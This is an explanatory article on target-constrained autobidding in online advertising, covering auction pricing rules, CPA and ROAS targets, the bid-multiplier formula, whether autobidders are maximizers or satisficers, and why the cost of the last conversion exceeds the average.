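# Target-constrained autobidding in online advertising auctions

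## Ad auctions, cost targets and the automated bidder

In target-constrained autobidding, an online advertiser gives software a goal, usually as many sales or sign-ups as possible, and one or two limits, such as a daily budget or an average cost per sale. The software, called an autobidder, then sets a separate bid in every ad auction the advertiser enters. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers at Google, describes three common products. The oldest buys as many clicks as a daily budget allows. A newer one, target CPA (cost per acquisition), buys as many sales or sign-ups as it can while keeping their average cost within a stated figure. Target ROAS (return on ad spend) does the same but also counts how much each sale is worth.

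An autobidder with a cost target is an agent with a limited goal. It stops buying when further sales would push the average cost past the limit, even if there is money left in the budget. It competes in the same auctions with bidders that have no such limit and spend their whole budgets. Whether limited goals can last in such a market, and how advertisers or platforms come to loosen them, are questions about agents in general as well as about advertising. Much of the answer depends on how platforms sell ads, so this section explains that first.

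### How an auction sets the price

A search results page has room for only a few ads, and the search engine auctions the positions each time someone types a query. Websites and apps sell their ad space in much the same way while the page loads. Google runs a separate auction for each ad location, such as the top of the results page. It decides which ads appear, and in what order, using a score called Ad Rank, which combines six factors: the bid, the quality of the ad and its landing page, the expected effect of extras such as a phone number, minimum quality thresholds, the context of the search (place, device, time and wording), and the closeness of the competition. An advertiser with a good ad can therefore beat a higher bid.

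Auctions also differ in what the winner pays. Under a first-price rule, winners pay what they bid, while under a second-price rule for a single item, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In the second-price auction, a bidder's own bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays, so she can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to her. Economists call such an auction truthful.

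Search engines adopted second-price rules after first-price auctions proved unstable. In 1997 the company later named Overture began to sell search ads by keyword, at a price per click, under a first-price rule. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) shows why this was unstable. Suppose there are two positions, one bringing 200 clicks an hour and the other 100, and three advertisers who value a click at $10, $4 and $2. The second advertiser bids $2.01 to be sure of a position. The first then needs only $2.02 to take the top one, the second answers with $2.03, and so on. Some advertiser can always gain by changing its bid, and those who react fastest have the advantage, so advertisers had a reason to spend money on bidding robots. Bidding software is therefore nearly as old as the keyword auction, and the early kind was built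 to exploit a pricing rule.

Google's AdWords Select, launched in February 2002, replaced this rule with what economists now call the generalized second-price auction, and Overture followed. The search engine ranks advertisers by bid, and each pays the next advertiser's bid plus a minimum increment of about a cent. If the three advertisers in the example bid their true values, the first pays $4 a click and the second $2, for hourly totals of $800 and $200, and neither would gain by changing its bid.

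That last result depends on the numbers, because an auction with several positions is not truthful in general. Suppose the lower position brought 199 clicks instead of 100. The first advertiser would earn 200 × ($10 − $4) = $1,200 an hour in the top position, but 199 × ($10 − $2) = $1,592 by bidding under $4 and dropping to second place. The simplest bidding formulas assume a truthful auction, which is an approximation in search advertising.

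Google's current rule uses Ad Rank instead of the raw bid. Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)* gives an example in which five advertisers have Ad Ranks of 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5, and an ad needs 40 to appear above the search results. The advertiser at 80 pays just enough to beat 50, and the one at 50 pays just enough to beat the threshold of 40. The next two appear below the results, where the minimum is 8, and the last does not appear. Unlike the textbook rule, Google's rule may also charge the higher-ranked ad more as the gap between two ads grows, because that ad is more certain to win.

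First-price auctions have come back outside search. Bigler (2019), in *Rolling out first price auctions to Google Ad Manager partners*, announced that Google Ad Manager, the system through which publishers sell their ad space, would switch fully to first-price auctions. By December of that year, Google had moved all traffic on its ad exchange. The change covered display and video ads but not Search or YouTube, according to MarTech's *Google Ad Manager adopting first price auctions for programmatic display, video*. A buyer who wins with a bid of $7 per thousand showings now pays $7, fees aside, so buyers use software that bids below what the space is worth to them. AdExchanger's *Google Switches To First-Price Auction* calls this bid shading. An autobidder in such an auction has to estimate its rivals' bids as well as the value of the ad. To help them, Google tells buyers after the auction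 the lowest bid that would have won.

### What the advertiser can limit

A conversion is the action the advertiser pays for, such as a sale, a sign-up, a phone call or an app download. Advertisers decide which actions to count and must set up tracking to report them. Google's autobidder counts only those actions toward its goal, so the quality of the goal depends on how carefully the advertiser defines them.

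*AiAds* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), which describes the automated advertising system at the Chinese search company Baidu, sets out the basic ratios. The conversion rate is conversions divided by clicks. The predicted conversion rate is a model's estimate, before the auction, of the chance that a particular click will lead to a conversion. CPA is cost divided by conversions, so an advertiser who spends $500 on clicks and gets 25 sales has a CPA of $20.

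ROAS is the value of the conversions divided by the spend. If those 25 sales brought in $2,000, the ROAS is $2,000 / $500 = 4, which Google writes as 400%. When every sale is worth the same, a CPA target has an equivalent ROAS target. At $80 a sale, for example, a target CPA of $20 and a target ROAS of 400% allow the same spending. The two targets are not equivalent for a shop that sells both shirts and expensive jackets, because CPA counts every sale equally, whatever its price.

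Both are averages, so a single conversion can cost more than the target. Google's *About Target CPA bidding* gives the example of a $10 target, under which the autobidder tries to get as many conversions as the budget allows at an average of $10 each. A sale that costs $4 can offset one that costs $16. A cost cap, the term Meta's API uses for the same kind of limit, is also an average. A budget limits total spending but not what each conversion costs.

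A bid cap, by contrast, applies to each auction separately, but it does not fix the cost of a conversion either. An advertiser who caps bids at $1 a click, and whose clicks convert 2% of the time, may pay up to $50 per conversion without exceeding the cap.

Sources differ on how strictly the average must meet the target. Aggarwal and colleagues define target CPA as a ceiling that the average must not exceed. Google tells advertisers that it will try to keep the cost per conversion equal to the target. In *Bid Strategy*, its guide for developers, Meta says it "strives" to meet a cost cap but does not guarantee adherence. A ceiling and an aim have the same effect as long as the cost target is what limits the bidder. They differ when something else, such as a small budget, keeps the average below the target, because a bidder that treats the target as an aim can then let costs rise.

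Google and Meta offer nearly the same bid strategies. The Meta names below are the ones advertisers see on screen, as listed in Jon Loomer's glossary entry *Bid Strategy*.

| Type of strategy | Google | Meta | Limit on the bidder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volume maximization | Maximize conversions; Maximize conversion value | Highest Volume; Highest Value | Budget only |
| Average cost | Target CPA | Cost Per Result Goal (cost cap) | Budget and average cost per conversion |
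| Average return | Target ROAS | ROAS Goal | Budget and average value per dollar spent |
| Bid cap | Maximum bid limit, as an option in some Target CPA strategies | Bid Cap | Budget and a ceiling on every bid |
| Manual bids | Manual CPC | No direct equivalent | Budget and the advertiser's own bid for each keyword |

Google allows bid limits in Target CPA only when it is set up as a portfolio strategy, which can cover several campaigns, and it advises against using the limits. Meta calls its cost cap, minimum ROAS and bid cap strategies "manual bidding", although its software still sets the bids. Until June 2026, Google presented its two target strategies as settings within its two Maximize strategies. It has since begun to list them under their own names, but the way they bid has not changed.

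The first row differs from the next two in what happens to leftover budget. According to Google's *About Maximize conversions bidding*, that strategy tries to spend the whole daily budget, and spending may jump for an advertiser who has been spending much less than that. Meta warns that its own version gives the advertiser no control over cost, and that costs can rise as the cheap opportunities run out. The drawback of a cost cap is that part of the budget may go unspent.

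### One auction, step by step

Suppose a shoe shop has set a target CPA of $20, and someone searches for leather boots on a phone. The platform first finds the ads that fit the query. Its models then estimate the chance that this person will click the shop's ad and the chance that a click will lead to a sale. The second estimate, say 4%, draws on signals such as the device, city, hour, the query's exact wording, and whether the person has visited the shop's site before.

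The autobidder then turns the target into a bid. If 4 clicks in 100 lead to a sale and the target is $20 per sale, a click is worth 4% of $20, or $0.80. The autobidder multiplies this value by a single number, the bid multiplier, to get the actual bid, and keeps adjusting the multiplier so that the limits hold over the whole campaign. On networks that charge for showing an ad instead of for a click, it also multiplies by the chance of a click. If that chance is 1%, one showing is worth 1% of $0.80, or $8 per thousand showings.

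The shop wins a position in the auction, the person clicks, and the shop pays $0.55 because the next competitor was not close behind. At that price and a 4% conversion rate, a sale costs $13.75 on average. The $6.25 gap between that and the $20 target is slack that the autobidder can spend on more expensive clicks elsewhere.

The person may buy the boots days after the click, and the tracking code reports the sale only then. Search Engine Journal's *Google Ads Bidding Strategies*, a trade guide from 2026, advises waiting for at least one full conversion cycle, the time a click takes to become a reported conversion, before judging a campaign. Google suggests evaluating over a period with at least 30 conversions.

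In the meantime, the autobidder relies on predictions, and its cost limit is only as reliable as they are. Suppose the shop buys 1,000 such clicks for $550. If 40 sales follow, as predicted, the CPA is $13.75. If only 20 follow, it is $27.50, well over the target, and the shop has already paid for the clicks. Google lists inaccurate predictions as one reason actual costs differ from the target, along with changes to the advertiser's site or ads and increased competition. A budget doesn't have this problem, because the platform can count its own charges as they occur.

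### From keyword bids to targets

Advertisers who bid by hand chose a price for each keyword and revised it as results came in, sometimes with simple rules that raised a bid when the ad appeared too rarely. Yang and colleagues explain why Baidu moved its advertisers from keyword bids to targets. Large accounts have too many keywords for anyone to manage well, and small businesses rarely have staff for the job. A keyword bid also puts one price on clicks that differ in time, place and intent. Google made a similar case for bids tailored to each auction, and its *Setting Smarter Search Bids* reports that more than 80% of its advertisers use automated bidding. That share is based on internal data from March and April 2021 and counts advertisers, not dollars. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Performance Max, a heavily automated campaign type, took 62% of spending on Google's Shopping ads, according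 to a report summarised in Search Engine Land's *Google search ad clicks hit five-year high as Q4 spend rises 13%*. Neither figure measures the automated share of all ad spending.

### The platform as auctioneer and bidding agent

Third parties can also run autobidders. On display exchanges, outside firms called demand-side platforms bid for advertisers. In search, an advertiser can use outside software to adjust targets and other settings while Google's own system sets the bid in each auction. An outside tool that sets search bids itself has coarser information, because Google reserves some signals for its own autobidder, including the browser, the operating system and the actual query. Edelman and colleagues reported that in 2006 Yahoo limited how often bidding software could change a bid, but not how often people could change bids by hand.

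The company that runs the auction therefore usually owns the advertiser's bidding agent too. It predicts the conversion rate, chooses the bid, sets the thresholds and the pricing rule, collects the payment, and reports the average cost to the advertiser. Its revenue is the sum of what the advertisers pay.

Aggarwal and colleagues state that a platform can earn from an advertiser at most the smaller of the advertiser's budget and the value of its conversions divided by its required return. When one of these limits is binding, revenue equals it. An advertiser with 25 conversions and a target of $20 per conversion can pay at most $500. Raising the target to $25 increases the maximum for the same 25 conversions to $625. A platform that bids for its customers can therefore gain when they loosen their limits, even if it follows their instructions exactly.

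But platforms also have a good reason to meet the targets that advertisers set. Yang and colleagues point out that advertisers who buy ads to generate sales spread their money over search, social media and video, and shift it toward whichever gives the best return. They conclude that a platform has to keep its returns competitive or lose advertisers' budgets. This reason is weaker where advertisers have few alternatives.

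## Formal analysis of one bidder: constrained maximizer or satisficer

Two kinds of agent could keep an advertiser's average cost per sale under $10. A constrained maximizer buys as many sales as the limit allows. A satisficer stops once it has enough sales, even if the limit would let it buy more. Both limit their spending, but they respond differently when someone loosens the limit or the market gets cheaper. The standard model of an autobidder can be solved by hand, and the solution shows whether the software is a maximizer or a satisficer.

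### The problem and the bid formula

Take one advertiser and hold every other bid fixed. Winning auction j brings a value vⱼ, which in a target CPA campaign is the expected number of conversions. A click with a 4% chance of leading to a sale has a value of 0.04. The auction also has a price pⱼ, the amount this advertiser has to pay to win it, which depends on the competing bids. Let xⱼ be 1 if the advertiser wins and 0 if not. With a budget B and a target cost per conversion T, the autobidder has to

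maximize Σ vⱼxⱼ (the total value won)

subject to Σ pⱼxⱼ ≤ B (spend within the budget)

and Σ pⱼxⱼ ≤ T × Σ vⱼxⱼ (spend within the target times the value won).

The last line is the average-cost limit multiplied out. Under a target ROAS, v stands for revenue and T for the inverse of the target.

Cost appears in the constraints but not in the objective. Aggarwal and colleagues call such an agent a value maximizer, in contrast to the utility maximizer of standard auction theory, which maximizes value minus payment. To a value maximizer, a dollar saved matters only if it can buy another conversion. The advertiser does not have to put a money value on each conversion, which can be difficult.

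To solve the problem, give each limit a multiplier that measures how much it costs the bidder. Let λ be the number of extra conversions that one more dollar of budget would bring. Let μ be the number of extra conversions the bidder could get if it were free to exceed the target's allowance, T × Σ vⱼxⱼ, by one dollar. A limit that does not hold the bidder back has a multiplier of zero. Subtracting each limit's cost from the objective and collecting the terms for auction j gives

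xⱼ × [(1 + μT)vⱼ − (λ + μ)pⱼ], plus a constant.

The auction is worth winning when the bracket is positive, that is, when pⱼ is below vⱼ(1 + μT)/(λ + μ). That threshold does not contain the auction's own price, so the bidder can compute it in advance and use it as the bid:

bid = v(1 + μT)/(λ + μ).

In a second-price auction, a bid of this size wins exactly the auctions that are worth winning. Aggarwal and colleagues state more generally that if the auction is truthful and the multipliers are correct, bidding by the formula wins the same auctions that a buyer who knew every price in advance would choose. In practice, the software has to estimate the multipliers from past data.

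Only v in the formula varies between auctions, so the fraction (1 + μT)/(λ + μ) is the bid multiplier, here in dollars per expected conversion. (The shoe shop's multiplier was the same quantity divided by T.) *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2023) swaps the meanings of λ and μ and rescales values so that T equals 1.

If only the target binds, λ is zero and the bid becomes v(T + 1/μ), which is always higher than vT. An autobidder with a $10 target and ample budget therefore bids more than $10 per expected conversion. *Online Bidding Algorithms for Return-on-Spend Constrained Advertisers* (Feng, Padmanabhan and Wang, 2022) derives the same formula for the rescaled values, where the bid is the value plus the value divided by the target's multiplier.

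Part of the reason is that bidding less than vT never helps. Raising a low bid to vT in a second-price auction adds only wins that cost T or less per conversion, and these cannot push the average above T. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) formally assumes that no sensible bidder with a target bids below vT. The extra 1/μ comes from using the savings on conversions that cost less than T to buy ones that cost more.

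If only the budget binds, μ is zero and the bid is v/λ. T drops out of the formula, so a target of $10 and a target of $50 produce the same bids. *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration* (2026) calls this budget-only problem Max Return bidding, and Google's Maximize conversions strategy addresses it. A target CPA campaign limited only by its budget should therefore bid like a campaign that maximizes volume with the same budget, and leave its target slack. Google's change of 17 August 2026 concerns campaigns in this position.

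*PRO-Bid* (2026) notes that a single multiplier is enough only when the objective and the target measure the same quantity. A shop might instead want to maximize revenue while limiting its cost per sale. If r is the expected revenue from a click and q is the chance of a sale, the same derivation gives a bid of (r + μTq)/(λ + μ). Two clicks with the same expected revenue get different bids if one will probably sell a shirt and the other has a small chance of selling a jacket. *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) writes the general bid as a weighted sum of this kind, with one term for the value and one for each additional constraint.

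### A price list with fifty conversions

Suppose the market offers ten conversions at each of five prices. The table adds them up, starting with the cheapest. Its last column shows the allowance left under a $10 target, which is $10 times the number of conversions, minus the total cost.

| Price of each | Conversions so far | Total cost | Average cost | Allowance left at a $10 target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
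| $4 | 10 | $40 | $4 | $60 |
| $8 | 20 | $120 | $6 | $80 |
| $12 | 30 | $240 | $8 | $60 |
| $16 | 40 | $400 | $10 | $0 |
| $20 | 50 | $600 | $12 | −$100 |

*AIGB* (2024) describes the best strategy as ranking opportunities by value per dollar and taking every one above a cut-off. The bidder's limits determine the cut-off.

With a $10 target and ample budget, the maximizer buys 40 conversions for $400. Any bid between $16 and $20 per expected conversion does this. At $18, it would bid 72 cents for a click with a 4% chance of a sale, compared with 40 cents if it bid the target. A bidder that bid the target would stop after the $8 conversions, with 20 conversions and $80 less spent than the target allows. The maximizer uses that $80 to buy ten conversions at $12 and ten at $16, which exceed the target by $2 and $6 each.

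The same table bounds the multiplier μ. Each $20 conversion exceeds the target by $10, so one more dollar of allowance would buy a tenth of one. Each $16 conversion exceeds the target by $6, so with one dollar less the bidder would lose a sixth of one. So μ lies between 1/10 and 1/6, and T + 1/μ lies between $16 and $20, as it should.

With a budget of only $120, the bidder buys the 20 cheapest conversions at an average of $6, and any bid between $8 and $12 wins exactly these. The target still leaves $80 of allowance, but the budget is spent. Lowering the target to $7 or raising it to $50 would change nothing, while another $120 of budget would buy ten more conversions at $12 each.

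The conversion counts are whole numbers because the budgets match the steps. With a budget of $200, the exact solution buys six and two-thirds conversions at $12. Aggarwal and colleagues say such fractions hardly matter when there are many auctions.

### The smaller of two multipliers

A bidder with a budget and a target can calculate the highest multiplier that each constraint allows and use the smaller one. *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling* (Yang, Zuo and Kim, 2026) proves that this is optimal for a bidder that must choose one multiplier for the rest of a campaign.

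Their method predicts total cost and total value over the remaining time as functions of the multiplier α. From these it computes α_B, at which predicted spending equals the remaining budget, and α_C, at which the campaign's average cost ends exactly on target. The theorem is that the best single multiplier is min{α_B, α_C}. A higher multiplier never wins less value, so the best choice is the highest one that breaks neither limit. The budget rules out every multiplier above α_B and the target rules out every one above α_C, which leaves the smaller of the two.

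On the price list with a $120 budget, α_B is between $8 and $12 and α_C is between $16 and $20, so the budget is the binding constraint. With a $1,000 budget, no value of α_B exists because the whole list costs only $600. In that case, Yang, Zuo and Kim set α_B to the top of the permitted range, and the target becomes the binding constraint.

Balseiro and colleagues had already proved a version of the rule in 2023, for a bidder facing a random stream of truthful auctions. They also showed that the multiplier is zero for whichever constraint, budget or target, has the higher limit. The two constraints bind at the same time only by coincidence, since the advertiser sets them separately. The 2026 theorem does not require truthful auctions, only that cost and value respond to the multiplier in a regular way.

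The analysis assumes that as the multiplier rises, value never falls and cost always rises, and that α_B and α_C exist whenever the limits can be met. The price list violates the second assumption because bids of $17 and $19 buy the same forty conversions, so it yields ranges instead of single numbers. Balseiro and colleagues point out that adding a little random noise to the bids smooths out such steps.

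The proof also needs the average cost to cross the target only once, so that multipliers below α_C meet the target and those above it exceed it. In the table, the allowance grows from $60 to $80, then shrinks and passes zero once. Balseiro and colleagues explain that in truthful auctions the average cost always crosses the target from below. Yang, Zuo and Kim check a stricter condition, under which every increase in the multiplier buys conversions that cost more than the target. It held in about 98% of 4,032 predictions on simulated auction data. In the remaining cases they use the smallest multiplier at which the average meets the target, a cautious choice that may leave some affordable conversions unbought. The theorem doesn't require this stricter condition. In the price list, it fails for the conversions at $4 and $8, yet the allowance still runs out only once.

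A single multiplier for the whole period could also be worse than a different one for each hour. Yang, Zuo and Kim bound the loss by the variance, across time intervals, of the value that one more dollar buys. If one more dollar buys the same value at every hour, varying the multiplier gains nothing. With truthful auctions and accurate predictions the variance is zero, because the most expensive conversion won at any hour costs exactly the multiplier. In other auctions the loss can be positive, and in any case their software recalculates the multiplier at every interval.

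Aggarwal and colleagues note that in auctions that are not truthful, such as search ads and first-price exchanges, the best bid may be a complicated function of the value. Balseiro and colleagues show that the bidder still scales its value by the multiplier, then bids what a profit-seeking buyer with that scaled value would bid in the same auction. The auction format changes the bid but not the bidder's goal, so it doesn't affect whether the bidder is a maximizer.

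Under the minimum rule, only one limit restrains the bidder at a time. Loosening the target has no effect if it is slack. Loosening the binding limit raises spending until the other limit binds or the supply of conversions runs out. With an ample budget, raising the target from $10 to $12 takes the bidder from 40 conversions for $400 to all 50 for $600.

### The satisficer test

Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" from "satisfy" and "suffice". A satisficer looks through the available options and takes the first one that meets a threshold of acceptability. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon replaced the finely graded payoffs of economic theory with a division into satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes. A person selling a house, for example, may regard any offer above a certain price as satisfactory and accept the first one. Simon thought people behave this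 way because they rarely have the information or the computing power to find the best option.

An agent with limits can still be a maximizer. Simon defined the classical, "substantive" kind of rationality as behavior suited to reaching given goals within given conditions and constraints. A household that gets the most it can out of a limited income is therefore a maximizer. A satisficer differs in that it may stop when it is within its limits and could still get more.

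Suppose an advertiser would regard ten sales at an average of $10 or less as good enough. A satisficer could stop after buying the ten $4 conversions or ten of the $8 conversions, because its rule does not rank acceptable outcomes. After buying ten conversions for $40, the target-constrained autobidder is within every limit it has, with $60 of allowance left. It goes on to buy thirty more because its objective counts the fortieth conversion as much as the first.

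A bidder that stops early is not necessarily a satisficer, though. An agent told to minimize its average cost would also buy only at $4, but it would be maximizing a different quantity. Yang and colleagues at Baidu observe that nobody sensibly maximizes return on investment by itself, because it is a ratio of profit to cost. Maximizing that ratio would shrink a campaign to its few cheapest sales.

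A better test is to see how the agent responds when the market improves. If ten conversions at $2 are added to the price list, a satisficer that needs ten sales can get them for $20 and has no reason to buy more. The autobidder buys the ten new conversions, which together cost $80 less than its $10 target allows. It uses that $80 to cover the excess on eight conversions at $20, which it could not buy before without missing the target. It ends with 58 conversions for $580, so its average cost is still exactly $10 and the whole gain has gone into volume.

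In the bid v(T + 1/μ), the term vT alone would keep the average within the target. The 1/μ comes from the objective and measures how far the bidder goes beyond that. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that a value maximizer at its optimum has usually reached either its budget or its target, unless more spending could bring no more value. A campaign that has money left and an average well under its target while more conversions are for sale is not behaving like the agent in this model.

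The software is therefore a constrained maximizer. Its goal is bounded only in the sense that someone has set two numbers it must not exceed. Its objective does not favor staying well below them.

### When the advertiser is the satisficer

The case for calling the bidder a satisficer starts with how the advertiser chooses the $10 target. To choose the most profitable target, a shop owner would have to know the whole price list, how it changes from week to week, and what each extra sale is worth after costs. Few small advertisers have any of this information. The owner more likely enters $10 because paying that much for a sale leaves a decent margin. This is satisficing as Simon described it: the owner picks an acceptable figure because finding the best one would take information and effort that the owner does not have.

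Cai and colleagues argue that a CPA target cannot fully express what an advertiser wants, and that advertisers with the same target may have different bidding preferences. They propose software that learns each advertiser's preferences from its bidding history. If they are right, one advertiser's $10 target might be a firm calculation and another's a rough idea of what is acceptable, but the standard formula treats the two identically.

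Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), offers another argument, which would make even the software a satisficer. Simon allowed that people can satisfice either by finding a satisfactory answer for a realistic picture of the world or by finding the best answer for a simplified one. An autobidder does the second, since its optimum belongs to a model in which predictions are accurate and one multiplier serves for hours at a time. But on this definition nearly every optimization program satisfices, including one that spends an unlimited budget on the most conversions it can find, because the definition concerns how an agent copes with complexity and not whether any result would be enough for it.

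Economists mostly model the advertiser as a maximizer too. In *Platform Competition in the Autobidding World* (2024), advertisers maximize total value under their own average-cost target. They choose strategically which target to report to each platform's bidder, so the reported target may differ from what they would accept. Yang and colleagues at Baidu treat advertisers as maximizing profit subject to a minimum return on investment, and convert that minimum into a target CPA. The target is the value of a sale times the share of conversions that become sales, divided by one plus the required return. If a sale is worth $80, one sign-up in four leads to a sale, and the advertiser requires a 100% return, the target is $80 × 0.25 / 2 = $10 per sign-up. Each sign-up is then worth $20, so this advertiser would profit from every conversion on the list that costs less than $20, and those are the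 forty that the software buys.

Other explanations for targets also don't assume satisficing. In one that Aggarwal and colleagues report, a company's management wants predictable results from the department or agency that buys its ads, so it asks for volume and sets a clear limit. Their survey also summarizes a 2023 paper by Perlroth and Mehta, in which targets serve as a defense against a platform that can change its auction rules after seeing the bids, for instance by raising its minimum prices. In that case, an advertiser who cares only about profit does better with a target-based bidder than with one that bids on marginal value.

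All of these are modeling assumptions or informal arguments, and none is based on observing how advertisers choose their targets. Plausibly, some calculate and others settle for a round number. But an advertiser who settles is satisficing only in the choice of target. The threshold applies to the average cost, and the problem has no setting for how many sales are enough. An advertiser who wants only ten sales, such as a plumber with ten free appointments, has to pause the campaign after the tenth. A $40 budget would give the same result on the original price list, but it would buy more sales if prices fell.

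In his 1955 paper, Simon also expected people to raise their standards when good options are easy to find and lower them when good options are scarce. An advertiser with the $120 budget, whose average cost per sale is $6 against a target of $10, may well decide that the budget is too small. The average rises to $8 at a budget of $240 and to $10 at $400. The report shows the target met each time, but the cost of the most expensive sale doubles from $8 at the $120 budget to $16 at the $400 budget.

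## Formal analysis of average-cost targets: what the last conversion costs

On the price list with fifty conversions, a bidder with a $10 target bought some conversions at $16 because cheaper ones kept the average down. Marginal cost, the cost of the last conversion, exceeds average cost in this way wherever further conversions cost more than earlier ones.

### How far the average lags

A smooth cost curve shows how wide the gap can be. Suppose that q conversions cost

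C(q) = a × q^k, with k greater than 1.

In C = a × q^k, a sets the general level of prices and k sets how fast they rise with volume. Buying 1% more conversions raises total cost by about k%. The average cost is a × q^(k−1). The marginal cost, the derivative of C, is k × a × q^(k−1), which is k times the average at every volume. With k = 1.6, an autobidder that keeps its average at $10 buys its last conversions at $16. The bid formula gives the same result. The marginal conversion costs (k − 1)T more than the target T, so 1/μ equals (k − 1)T and the bid T + 1/μ equals kT.

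Suppose 100 conversions cost $1,000 on this curve. Raising the target from $10 to $12 adds about 36 conversions for $626, or $17 to $18 each, while the reported average rises only to $12. Volume is proportional to T^(1/(k−1)) and spending to T^(k/(k−1)), so raising the target 20% here increases spending 63%. The effect is larger when prices rise more gently, because many conversions lie just above the old limit. With k = 1.2, the same 20% increase would nearly triple spending.

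### The target that maximizes profit

Let V be what a conversion is worth to the advertiser after every cost except advertising. Profit from q conversions is Vq − C(q), which peaks where the next conversion costs V. Varian's *Online Ad Auctions* (2009) applies the same condition to search clicks. Because marginal cost is k times average cost, profit peaks when the average is V/k, which is therefore the best target. If the advertiser sets the target at V instead, the bidder spends until the average cost reaches V and profit is zero.

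The table works this out for V = $16 and k = 1.6.

| Target CPA | Conversions | Spend | Cost of the last conversion | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $8 | 69 | $552 | $12.80 | $552 |
| $10 | 100 | $1,000 | $16.00 | $600 |
| $12 | 136 | $1,626 | $19.20 | $542 |
| $14 | 175 | $2,453 | $22.40 | $350 |
| $16 | 219 | $3,502 | $25.60 | $0 |

With a $16 target, the first 100 conversions earn $600 in profit and the next 119 lose all of it, at an average cost of about $21 each. Targets of $8 and $12 are close enough to the best target that each gives up less than a tenth of the maximum profit. But an advertiser who picks $12 pays the platform almost three times as much as one who picks $8, for about the same profit.

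A rule from manual bidding fails for average-cost targets. Search Engine Land's *How To Master Paid Search Bidding* repeats Varian's observation that an advertiser who bids the full value of a click should still make money, because the average price is nearly always below the bid. On the curve above, a bid of $16 per conversion produces a $10 average cost and a $600 profit, but a target CPA of $16 produces no profit. Some advertisers use bid caps for this reason.

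A target ROAS works the same way. If the shop keeps a margin m on each dollar of sales, it breaks even at a ROAS of 1/m and earns the most profit at k/m. Search Engine Journal compares a ROAS of 4.0 for product lines with 20% and 60% margins. The first line breaks even at 5, so at 4.0 it loses 20 cents per advertising dollar. The second breaks even at about 1.7 and, with k = 1.6, would earn the most at about 2.7, so a target of 4.0 forgoes profitable sales. According to the article, a practitioner's account without data, most advertisers set a target once, from past results or an industry benchmark, and rarely revisit it when costs change.

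In real markets, k is not constant. For any cost curve, the right target is the average cost of all the conversions that cost less than V. On the price list, an advertiser who values a sale at $18 should buy the 40 conversions that cost $16 or less, which a $10 target achieves. If ten conversions at $2 then appear, the right target falls to $8.40. An advertiser who keeps the $10 target also buys eight conversions at $20 and loses $2 on each. The right target can therefore fall when a market gets cheaper, while the right bid stays at $18. If all prices halve, however, the $10 target on the smooth curve remains correct, because V/k does not depend on a.

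### Estimating marginal cost with a simulator

In 2009, Varian, an economist at Google and Berkeley, wrote that advertisers could learn their cost curves only by experimenting with bids. He later explained the method in a video tutorial, and Rocket Clicks' *Hal Varian's New Bid Management Tutorial For AdWords* works through it with figures from Google's bid simulator. Raising a bid from $1.50 to $1.65 adds $15.30 in cost and 9 clicks, so each extra click costs $1.70. The advertiser should raise the bid if a click is worth more than that. The extra clicks cost more than the new bid, which could not happen in a truthful auction. This happens because, in an auction with several positions, moving up raises the price of the clicks the advertiser already had.

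The division also works for targets. Google's target CPA simulator estimates how much a campaign would have spent and how many conversions it would have won under other targets. Marvin's *Google AdWords Adds Bidding Tools For Target CPA And Target ROAS* describes the example Google showed when it launched the simulator, in which raising the target from $9.00 to $11.30 would add nearly $3,700 in spending and 175 conversions, or about $21 per extra conversion.

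Search Engine Roundtable's *New Google AdWords Automated Bidding Tools* gives the starting volume as about 740 conversions a week. That fits Marvin's figures, since 740 conversions at $9.00 cost $6,660 and 915 at $11.30 cost about $10,340, a difference of about $3,680. (Search Engine Roundtable puts the gain at about 280 conversions, which doesn't fit an extra $3,700. If both targets were met exactly, those 280 would cost about $17 each.) An advertiser who values a conversion at $20 would make $8,140 at the lower target and $7,960 at the higher one. The higher target's $11.30 average is far below $20, so nothing in the report would suggest a mistake.

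Two rows of a simulator are also enough to calculate k = 1 + ln(T₂/T₁) / ln(q₂/q₁), where q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of conversions at targets T₁ and T₂. k is about 2.1 for Marvin's figures and about 1.7 for Search Engine Roundtable's. With k = 2.1, an advertiser who values a conversion at $20 should set a target of about $9.50.

These estimates are modelled from the last seven days of auction data, according to Google's *Estimate your results with bid, budget, and target simulators*, and the simulators may offer no conversion estimate to an account with few conversions. For Search, Performance Max and App campaigns, they include conversions that Google expects to arrive later, but for other campaign types they count only those already recorded. They may also be unavailable for a campaign that reached or nearly reached its average daily budget in the past week. Advertisers with slack targets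 are therefore among the least likely to see what a further conversion would cost under a different target.

### Field measurements

Varian also estimated the gap. Using a private sample of Google's ad auctions, he calculated what would have happened if each advertiser had bid half as much. The auction rules determined the advertiser's new position and price, and he used a model of how clicks vary with position to estimate how many clicks she would have lost. An advertiser who could have halved her bid but did not must value those clicks at least as much as they cost her. From this, Varian concluded that advertisers' total value was 2 to 2.3 times their spending.

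Interpreting the figure as a cost ratio requires no assumption about what advertisers want. The clicks given up by halving the bid cost 2 to 2.3 times as much as the average click. This ratio is an average over all the clicks given up, so if each additional click costs more than the one before, the last click costs even more. The estimate is for clicks, not conversions, and comes from manual bidding nearly two decades ago. It also relies on a click model rather than an experiment in which bids were halved.

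*Valid and Unobtrusive Measurement of Returns to Advertising through Asymmetric Budget Split* (Hermle and Martini, 2022) describes an experiment in which LinkedIn randomly divides its users into two equal markets and runs a copy of each promoted job listing in each market. One copy gets 60% of the budget and the other gets 40%, and the market that gets the larger share is chosen at random. The copies differ only in budget, so the difference in applicants shows what the extra money buys. Comparing different listings with large and small budgets would be misleading, because an advertiser may spend more on a listing she already expects to do well.

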